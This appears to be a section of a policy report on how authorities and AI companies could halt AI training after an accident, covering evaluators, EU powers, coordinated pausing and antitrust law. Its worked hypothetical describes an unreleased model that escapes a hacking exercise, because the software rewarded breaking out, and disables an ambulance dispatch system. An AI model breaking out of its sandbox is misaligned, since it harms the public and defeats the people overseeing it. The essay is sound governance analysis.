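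Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. They would have "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. The comparison supports having someone on site, but the NRC's inspectors worked for an agency that could shut a plant down. Evaluators may hesitate to embarrass a company that can withdraw their access.

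Several governments have set up AI safety institutes. According to The Future Society, these institutes get early access to models partly because they can't punish the companies, while regulators with the power to punish companies often lack technical expertise. After an accident, an investigating body could borrow the institutes' staff, which would be quicker than hiring its own.

### Who may order a stop

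The company has to make the first stop, because nobody else can act within minutes. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, its monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune. The Future Society recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for AI, like those on stock exchanges. In the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index stops trading for 15 minutes. Unlike a share index, a training run is visible only to the company.

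Stopping other companies requires a public authority with legal power over them, as in all four of the broad halts compared earlier. Four cases are too few to prove much, but there is probably no other way to stop a company that does not want to stop.

The European Union comes closest to having this power over AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can also ask for other safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole EU. These might include a pause in training, but the article explicitly mentions only sales, so it is poorly suited to an accident involving an unreleased model.

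The European Commission is also unlikely to act quickly. It describes informal talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the team overseeing the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

American officials have no equivalent power. The RAISE Act will create an office that can demand more information after an incident but can't halt training. A federal law that allowed a halt should also specify what the government must show first. Judge Feldman blocked the drilling moratorium because the government had not explained why one company's accident justified stopping the others.

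### Could companies agree to stop?

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a failed test, rather than an accident, triggers a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a weapon. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

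Alaga and Schuett described four versions. The simplest relies on public pressure to make developers pause. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause.

The recombinant DNA moratorium shows that researchers can pause before an accident, as long as the list of activities to pause is short and clear. It supports the version that relies on public pressure less strongly, because the biologists had much less money at stake. Coordinated pausing might also make a company reluctant to run a difficult test, since a failure would stop its own work and annoy its competitors. The third version partly solves this problem because the auditor chooses the tests.

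Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could decide before a crisis which tests a company must pass before restarting. Amodei has also called for the leading companies to set "common safety standards". The chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's INPO suggest that such a body works best when a regulator backs it. It would also have to include small developers, or it could write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

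### Why an agreement to stop may be unlawful

American antitrust law is the main obstacle to a voluntary agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit production, without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit production.

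An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 a professional society told the US Supreme Court that its rule against engineers competing on price prevented cheap, unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument. An agreement to use the same safety test would be easier to defend, since each company could still release its model as soon as the model passed.

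On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegations that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders endorsed it, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. The subscribers also cite the open letter that AI employees signed in July.

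The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even if they would gain from what they ask for.

The weakest part of the lawsuit is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Companies can lawfully make similar decisions if each decides independently, and none of the four leaders promised to stop a particular activity. But competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, and a court might see a public proposal followed by three public endorsements as evidence of one. A promise that included a list of activities and a date would be more useful, but also easier to challenge in court.

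In his essay, Amodei had already asked the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety. They were partly talking about different things. A company can improve its monitoring or let evaluators in without consulting anyone, but it risks violating antitrust law if it agrees with its competitors on how long to delay a model.

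Others want the government to clarify antitrust law instead of making an exception to it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general advice on working with competitors at the end of the Biden administration, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked them to cover AI safety in the new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

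Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also wants to allow cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law. Joint testing and information sharing could reduce the danger, but companies may avoid them if they fear an investigation. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

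Guidance is probably enough for companies to share near misses and agree on tests, because these do little harm to competition. It is not enough for companies agreeing to halt together, because it explains when the agencies would sue but doesn't bind judges or prevent customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. Those companies would need Congress to protect them. The simplest solution is a halt ordered by a regulator with the legal power to do so, since a company that obeys such an order has not made an agreement with its competitors.

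### How far a stop should reach, and what should end it

The FDA's 2003 hold is the best model for deciding how far a halt should reach, because it covered only trials that shared a specific method with the French treatment. An equivalent halt in AI would cover a particular kind of training or testing. A halt on "advanced AI" would be much too broad. The first drilling moratorium shows the danger of choosing a poor boundary, because the department could not justify the depth limit it set.

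Each company should be able to restart separately, as the CDC's laboratories did in 2014, so that careful companies do not have to wait for careless ones. The CDC example is less useful for deciding which companies to stop, because the CDC was halting only its own laboratories.

The condition for restarting work should be something a company can meet itself, unlike the new government policy that virus researchers had to wait for. An AI company could show that it does not use the faulty method, or it could fix the fault and let outsiders try to reproduce it.

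A halt also needs a rule for what happens if investigators run out of time. If the halt ends automatically, a company can gain by withholding records, and if it continues automatically, officials have little reason to hurry. One solution is to let the halt expire only for companies that have handed over what investigators asked for. The regulator could extend the halt for the others, or for any company it has a specific reason to suspect.

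### One accident with two possible causes

Suppose Congress has created an investigator and a regulator with these powers. Larkfield, an invented company in California, is training an unreleased model to find security flaws in practice networks. One Monday the model breaks into a real ambulance dispatch system in New York State and disables it for six hours. A patient dies waiting for an ambulance.

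Larkfield stops the run within an hour. If anyone is still in danger, it must alert the emergency authorities within 24 hours. With the RAISE Act in force, it must report to New York's new office within 72 hours, while California would allow 15 days. If Larkfield has signed the EU code, it probably has to report the cyberattack within five days.

Nobody knows the cause yet. The regulator orders Larkfield and its five competitors to stop training models to hack. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the companies can keep selling their existing products and training models to do other things. Each company has to preserve its records, say which software it uses for the hacking exercises, and check whether its models have attacked anything outside those exercises.

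| Time since the order | If the cause is local | If the cause is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Investigators find that a Larkfield engineer connected the exercise to the real dispatch system instead of a copy | Investigators find that the exercise software rewarded models for breaking out; three competitors use the same software |
| Day 7 | All five competitors restart after evaluators check their connections | The two competitors that use other software restart |
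| Day 14 | Larkfield stays stopped while it changes its procedures | The regulator extends the order for Larkfield and the three competitors |
| Day 28 | Larkfield restarts after an outside check | All four restart after the supplier repairs the software and evaluators fail to make the models break out |

If the cause is local, the five competitors lose a week each, or 35 company-days. If it is shared, two lose a week and three lose four weeks, for a total of 98 company-days. Stopping all five for four weeks would have meant losing 140 company-days in either case.

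The initial order is the same because the regulator has the same evidence on the first day. As in the worked example of a shared flaw, later findings should change how widely the halt applies. In practice, investigators might find both a careless engineer and faulty software. They should then treat the software as a shared cause, even if the engineer's mistake alone would explain the death.

### Would companies hide their accidents?

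A company has less reason to report an accident if the report will halt its work. Suppose a halt would cost $20 million, and a company that hides an accident has a one-in-five chance of being caught and having to halt anyway. The fine for hiding it would have to exceed $80 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, which is more than enough.

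Higher fines would not be enough on their own, because few companies expect to get caught. On-site evaluators and whistleblower protections would make accidents harder to hide. Companies may also be more willing to report an incident if the resulting halt includes their competitors, since they would not fall as far behind. Such a halt could tempt a struggling company to exaggerate an incident to stop the leaders, so the investigator should check the company's evidence before anyone extends the halt.

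### Would foreign developers carry on?

An American order would not stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China. Amodei put the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so a 14-day halt would use up roughly 4% to 8% of it. Losing that much time is tolerable to check a serious danger, but repeated or open-ended halts would be much harder to defend.

Foreign governments may also have their own reasons to act. China froze its robotaxi industry on its own in 2026, and a Chinese developer with the same flaw could have the next accident. American investigators could send that developer a technical warning even if the two countries had not agreed to stop together.

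According to ABC News, Amodei suggested that rival countries could start with agreements that are easier to reach, such as a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses like making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. Checking what happens inside a data centre is harder than counting missiles, so countries would probably need to develop ways to verify the limit first.

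### Would a halt protect the leading companies?

A halt that lets companies keep selling existing products is easier on those whose products are already popular. A large company can live on subscription revenue for a month, while a start-up may have to keep paying staff with no product to sell. In 1907 the New York Clearing House refused to help a non-member, which is a reason not to let established companies make the decisions in a crisis.

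The best protection is to keep the leading companies out of the decision. They can supply evidence, but the regulator should choose which activity stops. A small company that does not use the suspect method should be able to restart at once. The government could also pay for the outside checks, which would otherwise burden small companies most.
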